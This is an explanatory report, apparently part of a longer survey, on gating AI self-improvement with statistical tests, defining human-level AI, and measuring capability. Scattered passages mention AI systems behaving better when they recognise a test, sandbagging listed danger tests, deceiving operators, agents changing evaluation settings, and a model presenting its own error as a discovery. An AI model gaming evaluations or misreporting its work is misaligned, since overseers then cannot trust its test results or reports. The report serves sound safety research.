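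Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks often do far better on new data than worst-case theory predicts. Unbounded capacity removes the guarantee but doesn't mean the system will fail. They also leave open how to compute a cap that stays valid when a system changes several parts of itself at once. The guarantee also holds only if the gate stays fixed or any change to it preserves the cap.

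### Limiting what the system learns from the test

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) limits the feedback a system gets from testing, but not the candidates it can propose. The paper's method, REUSE, uses one hidden test set for the whole run and reveals to the system only which candidate, if any, was accepted. The system can still learn freely from separate development data. Since the hidden test affects later candidates only through these decisions, the developer can count every possible sequence of decisions and treat all the resulting candidates as if they were fixed in advance.

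A simplified version of this count, using Hoeffding's inequality with 10,000 pass-or-fail cases and 95% confidence, shows how much each kind of feedback costs:

| Candidates tested | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One | 1.4 |
| 1,000 fixed in advance | 2.3 |
| 1,000 in sequence, with only accept or reject revealed, stopping after ten acceptances | 5.4 |
| 1,000 in sequence, with only accept or reject revealed, and any number of acceptances | 18.7 |
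| 1,000 in sequence, with exact scores revealed | 68 |

These are worst-case margins, and most systems would not exploit the feedback so thoroughly. The margins still show why a gate should reveal little and accept rarely. REUSE gets smaller margins by comparing the two versions on each case and counting only the cases where one passes and the other fails. Suppose the versions differ on 10% of cases, the system proposes one candidate per round, and the allowed chance of any false acceptance is 5%. Sun and colleagues' formula then puts the smallest improvement the gate can reliably detect at about 1.0 point in the first round and 2.6 points in round 100 after five acceptances.

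One experiment tested REUSE on a program that classifies types of forest cover. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds, and the experiment included 30 runs with 2,000 hidden test cases and 30 with 10,000. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods were not real improvements, as measured on 50,000 further examples, while REUSE accepted no such changes. The final programs performed within 0.04 percentage points of those from the best competing methods, so here the stricter gate provided assurance with little loss of performance but did not produce a better program. Accepting a harmful change could matter much more in a more general agent.

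### Using new test cases each time

The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues freezes each candidate, then tests it on newly drawn cases. Each test can still produce an error, and the risk grows with the number of attempts, so the method divides a total error budget among them. If the total is 5%, attempt k can receive 0.05/(k(k + 1)), and these shares never add up to more than 5%, even over an endless run. An attempt uses up its share even if it fails.

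The gate can also check results as they arrive. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on the candidate in each test case, so the stake grows when the candidate does better than the current version and shrinks when it does worse. If the candidate is no better, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The gate can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20, or a higher figure if the attempt has a smaller share of the budget. Ordinary tests don't allow this, because checking repeatedly and stopping when the results look good raises their error rate.

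Detecting a small improvement takes many test cases. Suppose a change truly adds one percentage point and the developer wants an 80% chance of accepting it. With Wu and colleagues' formula for a simple Hoeffding test, about 180,000 cases are enough if the whole 5% allowance for wrongly accepting a change goes to this one attempt, and about 454,000 if this is the 100th attempt. More specialized tests can need fewer, but a developer whose test cases each involve hours of agent work may not be able to run even 180,000.

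Testing too little can also let through changes that don't help. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each, in which a gate adjusted the settings of a numerical method after only eight test cases per proposal. At one accuracy setting, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that had no effect or was harmful.

The guarantee is also narrower than Schmidhuber's. It covers a stated score on a stated set of tasks, while the Gödel machine's proof covers the system's whole expected future, including later rewrites. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* found that current scores predict the results of later rewrites poorly. An edit may also change which tasks the agent later faces. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) widens the margin to allow for that shift, though Wu and colleagues point out that the safety of the combined system remains unproved.

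### What capability tests leave out

Systems with different goals can earn equal capability scores. In the virtual world of keys and chests, for example, an agent that valued keys and one that valued open chests would have earned similar scores while keys were scarce, so a gate that tested them there could have accepted either. Neither gate in the two-gate rule tests a system's goals, so the rule would also accept a change that altered them if the error fell far enough and the capacity stayed under the cap.

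The Gödel machine does better in one respect, because it evaluates each rewrite with its current utility function. A valid proof therefore shows that the new code serves the old goal, provided the axioms are true. This method requires an explicit utility function, which a trained language model doesn't have, and the proof gives no reason to think the old goal was good.

A developer can test for harmful behavior directly, but rare failures are hard to exclude. If a changed system passes 10,000 independent safety tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million tasks. This figure assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it can recognize a test and behaves better when it does, more tests only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests.

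## Choosing a definition of human level

A developer who plans to restrict an AI system once it reaches human level has to decide which test score counts as human level. Most published definitions describe artificial general intelligence (AGI). Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper on military technology, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. The definitions differ enough that one system can meet some of them but not others.

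*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human level" has no well-defined meaning. People differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and nobody has set a standard for which tasks to include, how to combine abilities or what budget to allow. This is a good reason to choose a definition rather than try to discover one. A developer can still decide each of these points, and should do so before seeing the results.

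### The choices every definition makes

"Human" can mean the median adult, an expert, the best person alive or a whole organisation. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, uses a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with fluent, literate people. An organisation is much harder to match because it pools the skills of many specialists. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) excludes such pooled ability from its standard.

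Even the median is a demanding threshold if a system must beat it on every cognitive faculty. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties and describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten as matching at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people beat the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, 1 person in 1,024 would. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, about 1 in 11 would. The LessWrong post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* similarly complains that people call AGI a human-level milestone and then set a threshold almost no human meets.

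A definition of human level also depends on which tasks it includes. Most definitions leave out physical work, and some count only work that people pay for. Morris and colleagues would also test whether a system can learn new skills and recognize when it needs help.

Cost and speed can change whether a system counts as human level. A system that matches an expert's work at a thousand times the price has reached human level in quality but would not replace any experts. A system that is worse than an expert but very cheap is more worrying for anyone trying to limit self-improvement, because a developer can run thousands of copies of it.

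A definition also has to specify how often the system must succeed. Suppose a system solves a task on 90% of independent attempts. It passes 99.9% of the time if one success in three attempts is enough, but 73% of the time if all three must succeed.

Whether a system reaches human level can depend on the tools it has. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures searching, not memory. They recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, and giving the human participants the same tools. Morris and colleagues think the right comparison may depend on the task. For example, they would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids. Results also depend on the scaffold, which is the software around the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolved a scaffold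 that roughly tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score. A model judged to be below human level may therefore reach it with a better scaffold.

### Conversation, employment and learning

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test in 1950. A judge exchanges written messages and tries to tell whether a person or a machine is replying. Modern language models pass some versions, and Morris and colleagues note that in practice the test often measures how easily people are fooled. It is also a poor guide to whether a system can improve itself, because a system might converse well enough to pass without being able to train a model, or write excellent training code but fail because it answers too quickly.

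The computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested an employment test in 2005. A machine passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the share of jobs it can do acceptably measures its progress. This scale is tied to useful work, but the share depends on whether one counts job titles, workers or wages. OpenAI's charter uses a similar standard, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues object that some abilities have no clear price, and that a system may be able to do a job long before law or custom allows it. They would judge a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

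*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) combines the two ideas in a "Turing-AGI Test". The subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary office software. A judge then designs several days of work, which may include training. Because the judge invents the tasks, a developer can't prepare the system for them.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 to measure instead how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarizes his argument that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can increase with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. Two systems may reach the same final score in a game, but if one masters it after ten rounds and the other needs ten million, the first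 is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also favors measuring the speed of adaptation, arguing that no system with finite resources could match people directly at everything.

Learning speed matters for limiting self-improvement because a fast learner's test results go out of date sooner. But a slow learner with a large budget can acquire the same dangerous skill, so a developer can't rely on learning speed alone.

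### Percentiles, ability scores and superintelligence

Morris and colleagues define five levels of performance instead of a single threshold. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general form. They rate AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as Superhuman but narrow. They rate the leading language models of September 2023 as Emerging and general, because those models reached Competent on some tasks, such as writing short essays, but not on most.

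To be rated at a general level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or say what share is enough, though they expect it to be very high but probably below 100%. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), build on the scheme by adding graded levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues allow only "narrow" and "general".

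Nick Bostrom set a higher standard in a 2014 book, which defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A system that narrowly beats the best person at everything would be Superhuman under the percentile scheme but arguably not superintelligent, because Bostrom's definition requires a large margin.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists based on more than a century of human test results, and weight each at 10%. The abilities include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning on unfamiliar problems, visual processing, speed, and storing new long-term memories. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI. In October 2025, they scored the 2023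 model GPT-4 at 27% and the 2025 model GPT-5 at 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

Those totals are for models that have since been replaced, and people assigned them partly by judgment, so other graders could reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with naming its comparison group precisely, but notes that the definition doesn't specify whether an ability counts if the system shows it only when prompted. An AI system that can plan a research project when asked would pose quite different problems for a developer than one that starts the project unasked.

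Legg's "minimal AGI" sets a lower standard, met by an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI* explains that "full AGI" would add exceptional human achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and that superintelligence would go beyond that. To pass Legg's proposed test, a system must complete a suite of typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it must fail to find a weak point after months of searching. The search matters because a system could pass every task on a finite list and still fail an ordinary task that isn't on it, which can be enough to show that it falls short.

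The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, argues that Legg moved the goalposts by defining AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Marcus considers this a subtle but dramatic change from the meaning the two had publicly discussed a year earlier. A company whose safety commitments depend on the word "AGI" could similarly change what they require by redefining the word, without editing their text.

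| Definition | People | Tasks | Cost, speed, reliability and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's test | Whoever the machine is mistaken for | Written conversation | Reliability is how often judges are wrong; the rest is open |
| Nilsson's employment test | People who do the jobs | Ordinary jobs | Work must be acceptable; the rest is open |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Humans in general, by a wide margin | Virtually all domains of interest | Open |
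| Chollet's efficiency | No fixed group | Learning new skills | Counts prior knowledge and experience as costs |
| Levels of AGI | A chosen percentile of skilled adults | Most cognitive tasks, including learning | Requires reliable performance; tools depend on the task |
| Ten-ability score | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | Speed counts for a tenth; false recall lowers the score; search tools can hide weak memory |
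| Minimal AGI | A typical person | Cognitive tasks people typically do | No weak point after months of searching; the rest is open |

### A universal measure with no human mark

A formula that scored every possible agent on one scale would seem to avoid these choices. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed one, based on the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

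Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
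- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine".
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that only keeps track of which actions earned rewards scores higher.

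The weights follow Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that rule as a basis for defining intelligence. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that, as a result of this rule, environments of at most 100 bits determine almost the whole score, although nearly all environments are more complex.

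Developers can't use the formula to determine when a system passes human level. Nobody can compute K exactly, because ruling out every shorter program would require solving the halting problem. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on estimating the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but they note that turning the formula into a practical test isn't straightforward. Legg and Hutter didn't know how a person would score. They suggested that people might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialized for the human senses.

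An estimate would still depend on the reference machine. In effect, this is the programming language used to measure complexity, and a description that is short in one language may be long in another. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the difference can be in general:

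1. Take any policy that a computer can follow, such as always pressing the same button.
2. Imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever after the agent departs from it.
3. Choose a reference machine on which this environment has an extremely short description, so that it gets almost all the weight.
4. Any agent that departs from the policy early now loses nearly everything, so the button-presser scores close to the maximum.

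The same method can bring the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the original machine, close to the minimum. These machines are contrived, but Leike and Hutter report that nobody has found a principled way to pick the right one. A person and the AI system being compared could therefore each score high or low depending on the machine chosen. Even with an agreed machine and a perfect estimate, someone would have to decide whose score marks human level.

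### One uneven system, several verdicts

Suppose a developer measures how much acceptable work a system does per hour on five parts of AI research, using a scale on which a human expert scores 1. The system scores 3.0 for writing code, 1.5 for mathematics, 1.1 for summarizing papers, 0.8 for designing experiments and 0.4 for choosing problems.

| Summary | Result | Has it passed the expert? |
|---|---|---|
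| Mean | 1.36 | Yes, by 36% |
| Number of abilities above 1 | 3 of 5 | Yes, if a majority is enough |
| Geometric mean | 1.10 | Yes, by 10% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.88 | No |
| Mean with each score capped at 1 | 0.84 | No |
| Lowest score | 0.4 | No, it is less than halfway there |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, explains that the different kinds of mean belong to one family and differ in how far a high score can make up for a low one. The ordinary mean allows this freely. The geometric mean, here the fifth root of the product of the scores, allows it less, and the harmonic mean less still. At the far end of the family, only the lowest score counts.

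The harmonic mean also reflects how long a whole project takes. Suppose a project has five parts, each of which takes the expert an hour. The system needs 20 minutes for the code, 40 for the mathematics, about 55 for the papers, 75 for the experiments and 150 for choosing problems, or about 5 hours and 40 minutes in all. It is slower than the expert, even though its arithmetic mean score is 1.36. Doubling its coding speed would raise that mean to 1.96 but shorten the project by only 10 minutes. The harmonic mean is therefore the better summary for a project that needs every part, but on a project that is nearly all code, the system is already about three times as fast as the expert.

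The capped mean resembles the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, in which no ability can earn more than its full 10%. Fourati criticizes their total for letting strengths hide serious weaknesses, which is a fair complaint about a total such as 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend publishing the whole profile, since a system could score 90% and still be unable to store a memory. But with capped scores, a system can reach 100% only by having full marks in every ability, whichever mean the evaluator uses. The choice of mean affects how close a system appears to be to human level, which matters to anyone who wants a warning before it gets there.

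GPT-5's profile from 2025 shows how large that effect can be. A geometric mean of ten scores is zero if any one is zero, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories. Fourati reports 16% only because the method replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If that score rose to 30% of full marks, the ordinary mean would rise from 57% to 60%, and the geometric mean from zero to about 54%. A developer who tracked only the geometric mean could see almost no progress for years and then a sudden jump after a single weakness disappeared.

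Counting abilities has a similar weakness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a system that exceeds people in 80% of domains may be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which domains remain. It adds that requiring expert performance at *all* tasks is still a coherent definition, even if a system's abilities are very uneven.

### One general threshold or several specific ones

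The main advantage of a general threshold is that nobody has to predict which ability will cause harm. A list of dangerous abilities covers only those that somebody thought of, and a system that learns well can acquire others. Abilities that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Morris and colleagues expect the most extreme risks to emerge at the Virtuoso and Superhuman levels, where a system that outperforms its operators at a broad range of tasks might deceive them to pursue a badly specified goal. A general threshold also addresses a loophole in ability lists, since a developer could train a system to do poorly on the few listed tests without making it much less capable overall.

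A general threshold can come very late, though. If all five scores in the example grow at the same rate and the developer waits until the lowest one reaches 1, the system will by then write code 7.5 times as fast as the expert. It will have passed the expert at coding when its score for choosing problems was only about 0.13. If the danger comes from code, such as software that breaks into other computers, a general threshold gives no protection between those two points.

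Hendrycks and colleagues name several types of AI that might arrive before or after AGI. One can engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, another can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and a third can run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its own existence. They call a system "recursive AI" if it does all AI research and development without people and produces markedly more advanced systems. None of these needs to match a well-educated adult at music or visual puzzles. The OpenAI agents that changed evaluation settings in July 2026 also did not need to be at human level in general to do so.

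The order in which a system gains abilities also matters. Morris and colleagues warn that a system could be dangerous if it became strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning, and a general average would hide this. They also note that specific thresholds have a drawback, because a public test of a dangerous ability gives malicious people something to optimize for. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the test private, but then outsiders can't easily check the result.

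Specific thresholds need not be set at human level. Scientific American argues that what matters for self-improvement is whether a system can reliably redesign and upgrade itself, whatever people call it. A system with half an expert's ability might meet Good's 1959 condition, that a machine be good enough to help design a better one, if thousands of copies could run cheaply. A threshold for self-improvement should depend on how much the system's work speeds up the development of its successor, which some companies now try to measure directly.

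For limiting self-improvement, thresholds on particular abilities therefore seem the better main defense, with a general threshold to catch whatever they miss. The general threshold should be easy to trigger, because it is meant to prompt a closer look. In the five-ability example, a rule that calls for a review once any three abilities pass the expert would already apply, but a rule based on the lowest score would not yet apply.

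## Measuring whether a system has passed human level

A rule that calls for a review once several abilities pass an expert's needs a reliable way to tell when one of them has. For a single ability, such as repairing training runs that have crashed, a developer can find out in five steps:

1. Choose tasks that resemble the real work, before seeing how any model does on them, and keep them private.
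2. Obtain a human baseline by having people of a stated kind attempt the same tasks with the same instructions and tools.
3. Fix the time, money and number of attempts that each side may use.
4. Score both sides by the same standard, preferably with graders who don't know whose work they are reading.
5. Calculate how much of the difference could be due to chance.

The last step often doesn't settle whether the system has passed human level. Suppose engineers repair 55 of 100 crashed runs and the model repairs 62. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95% interval for the model's lead runs from about −7 to +21 percentage points, so the model may be better or worse than the engineers. It would take about 380 tasks for a seven-point lead to rule out a tie. A developer should decide beforehand what to do if the result is "undecided".

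### Time horizons

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure AI systems against people. It introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group estimates it. The tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. For most of them, METR pays skilled contractors, who have about five years of experience on average, to finish as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. The model attempts each task six times, with limits on running time and on how much text it may generate.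 Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and a sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one-half.

If h is 16 hours and a is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 4-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 64-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 4 hours, and its 99% horizon is only about 10 minutes. A developer deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised should look at a high reliability level. For a dangerous ability, a 50% threshold may be too strict, because an agent that succeeds once in ten attempts can try many times. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the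 result.

A model with a 50% horizon of a given length can succeed consistently at some tasks of that length and fail consistently at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

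The formula doesn't define human level. One could compare the model with the contractors, whose time horizon is about 1.5 hours according to Lewis (2026), in *General capability*. The best models passed that long ago, but Lewis warns against concluding that they are ten times better than software engineers. The contractors were new to the code and in a hurry. When METR tried tasks from maintaining its own software, its engineers were about ten times faster than the contractors. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours would take someone who knows the code less than two.

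### When the test runs out of hard tasks

In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of at least 16 hours and a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail, and it needs tasks both shorter and longer than the task length at which success falls to one-half to locate that length. METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours from that set of tasks as unreliable.

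The problem began with the previous generation. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. The two models' intervals overlap too much to establish which model has the longer horizon.

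Uncertainty about the human times affects the whole scale. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between contractors would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting the contractors' failed attempts, which METR leaves out, makes the tasks look longer and raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is less uncertain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger contractors, which might also change the trend. METR (2026) had already re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier intervals.

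The horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve, so a model can succeed at more tasks and get a shorter horizon. Lewis reports that changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it had failed lowers its horizon by about 25%. Without those failures, the best-fitting curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

In November, METR published a new version with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

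The results were different on the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers judged useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) suggests this is because training by rewards is harder to apply where no program can check the answer, as in choosing a new research direction.

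A week-long horizon is also weak evidence that a system can do a week of ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% reliability with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's estimates are converted from a capability index rather than measured directly, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But METR's own results also suggest some gap, since the agents it tests do worse on messier tasks and when people grade the whole piece of work.

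### How a capability index works

A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score per model, which helps because few models have taken all the same tests. The most widely used is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from a research group that tracks AI progress. It relies on item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams in which different people answer different questions. As Lewis sets it out, the model behind the index is

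score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, so the two models are 3 units apart. If the weaker model scores 50% on a second benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty equals the model's capability. Models that took only the second benchmark can then be placed on the same scale. In practice, software fits C, D and α to all the known scores at once. The scores cover about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, but most model-benchmark pairs have no score.

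The scores alone don't fix a zero point or a unit. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Its December 2025 table lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154 (interval 151.5 to 158.4) and GPT-5.2 at 152 (interval 149 to 157). These two results are too close to rank the models with confidence.

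A single score also hides uneven abilities. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Fable leads on software benchmarks, 167 to 164, while Astra has a record 170 in mathematics.

None of these numbers marks human level, because the index ranks only AI models. Epoch AI could add people by having them take the benchmarks, but a shared scale might not describe people well. Lewis points out that one score can summarize a language model's abilities because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. People's abilities also vary together, but in a different pattern, so a person's score would depend heavily on which benchmarks the index included.

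### Lewis's argument about units

Lewis goes further and argues that no existing scale of AI capability has equal units. One degree on a thermometer is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but a rise from 27% to 50% on a capability index counts as one unit only because someone chose a particular S-shaped curve, σ. The data barely constrain that choice. Researchers found that a straight line cut off at both ends explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-shaped curve.

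One could instead choose benchmarks that all separate models equally sharply. Each unit would then have a fixed meaning in terms of the odds of answering correctly. Lewis replies that this measures skill at answering benchmark questions, and nobody knows how that converts into skill at the work itself.

Time horizons have the same problem, even though they are measured in fixed units of time. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If equal numbers of minutes meant equal gains in capability, this one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that horizons grow exponentially partly because the time people need for a task multiplies with each step in difficulty. On METR's earlier tasks, each doubling of the horizon corresponded to an increase of only about 6 percentage points in the share of tasks solved.

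*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) supports part of this with a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

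The argument undermines claims about how much better one system is than another, and it makes changes in an index's growth rate hard to interpret. It is much less of a problem for claims about which one is better. A developer can therefore still determine whether a system has passed human level at a particular kind of work, if people and the system attempt the same tasks. But the developer can't tell from the scores how far past human level the system is, or treat "ten points short" as a fixed amount of warning.

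### Anthropic's direct comparisons with people

Two of Anthropic's tests compare models with researchers on AI research tasks. In the one on speeding up training code, Claude Mythos Preview achieved an average speedup of about 52×, compared with 4× for a skilled person. Claude Opus 4 had averaged about 3× in May 2025, so models went from slightly below the human figure to far above it within a year. The human figure is for one working day and doesn't show how far the same researcher would get in a month, but the gap is wide enough that Claude Mythos Preview seems to have passed human level on this task.

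The other test concerns judgment. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had pursued a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It rated the best model's idea better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' ideas better only about 20% of the time.

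Even a model no better than the researcher would make the better choice in most of the moments where the researcher went wrong, so these percentages are easy to misread. Suppose the two are equally good and the quality of their choices varies independently. If the moments divide evenly into the researcher's worse half and better half, the model makes the better choice in 75% of the worse half and 25% of the better half. The actual results, 64% and 20%, are both a little lower. This comparison is rough because Anthropic did not divide the moments that way and the 20% covers several models rather than the best one. It still suggests that models were somewhat worse than Anthropic's researchers at choosing the next step in spring 2026. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because it compares models on the same moments.

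### Tests on broader work

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which graders judge its work at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the index with 240 projects in 23 fields, and the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. Human level on this index is probably below 100%, because a second professional wouldn't always match the first. Finding out how far below would require having professionals redo some of the projects.

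Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. They count that as failure because a manager would have sent back every piece. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of runs produced none, then presented this as a discovery about the models it was testing. For a developer who wants to automate research, that mistake is more worrying than the 65% score, because an unsupervised agent would have built its next experiment on it.

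Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November. Fable 5.2 reached 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capability index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Whether they have reached human level on that task therefore depends on whether they are compared with employees or contractors. The test also leaves out some successes, since Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

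*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tests models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of each question, their average score fell to 86%. Mistakes in interpreting images made up 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it shows where models are weak but is a poor measure of how often they fail in general.

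### What can distort the result

**Saturation** hides differences at the top of a test. Anthropic notes that scores on many benchmarks level off below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or impossible. If 5% of the answer key is wrong and experts score 93%, a perfect system would score 95%, and on a small test that two-point lead could be luck.

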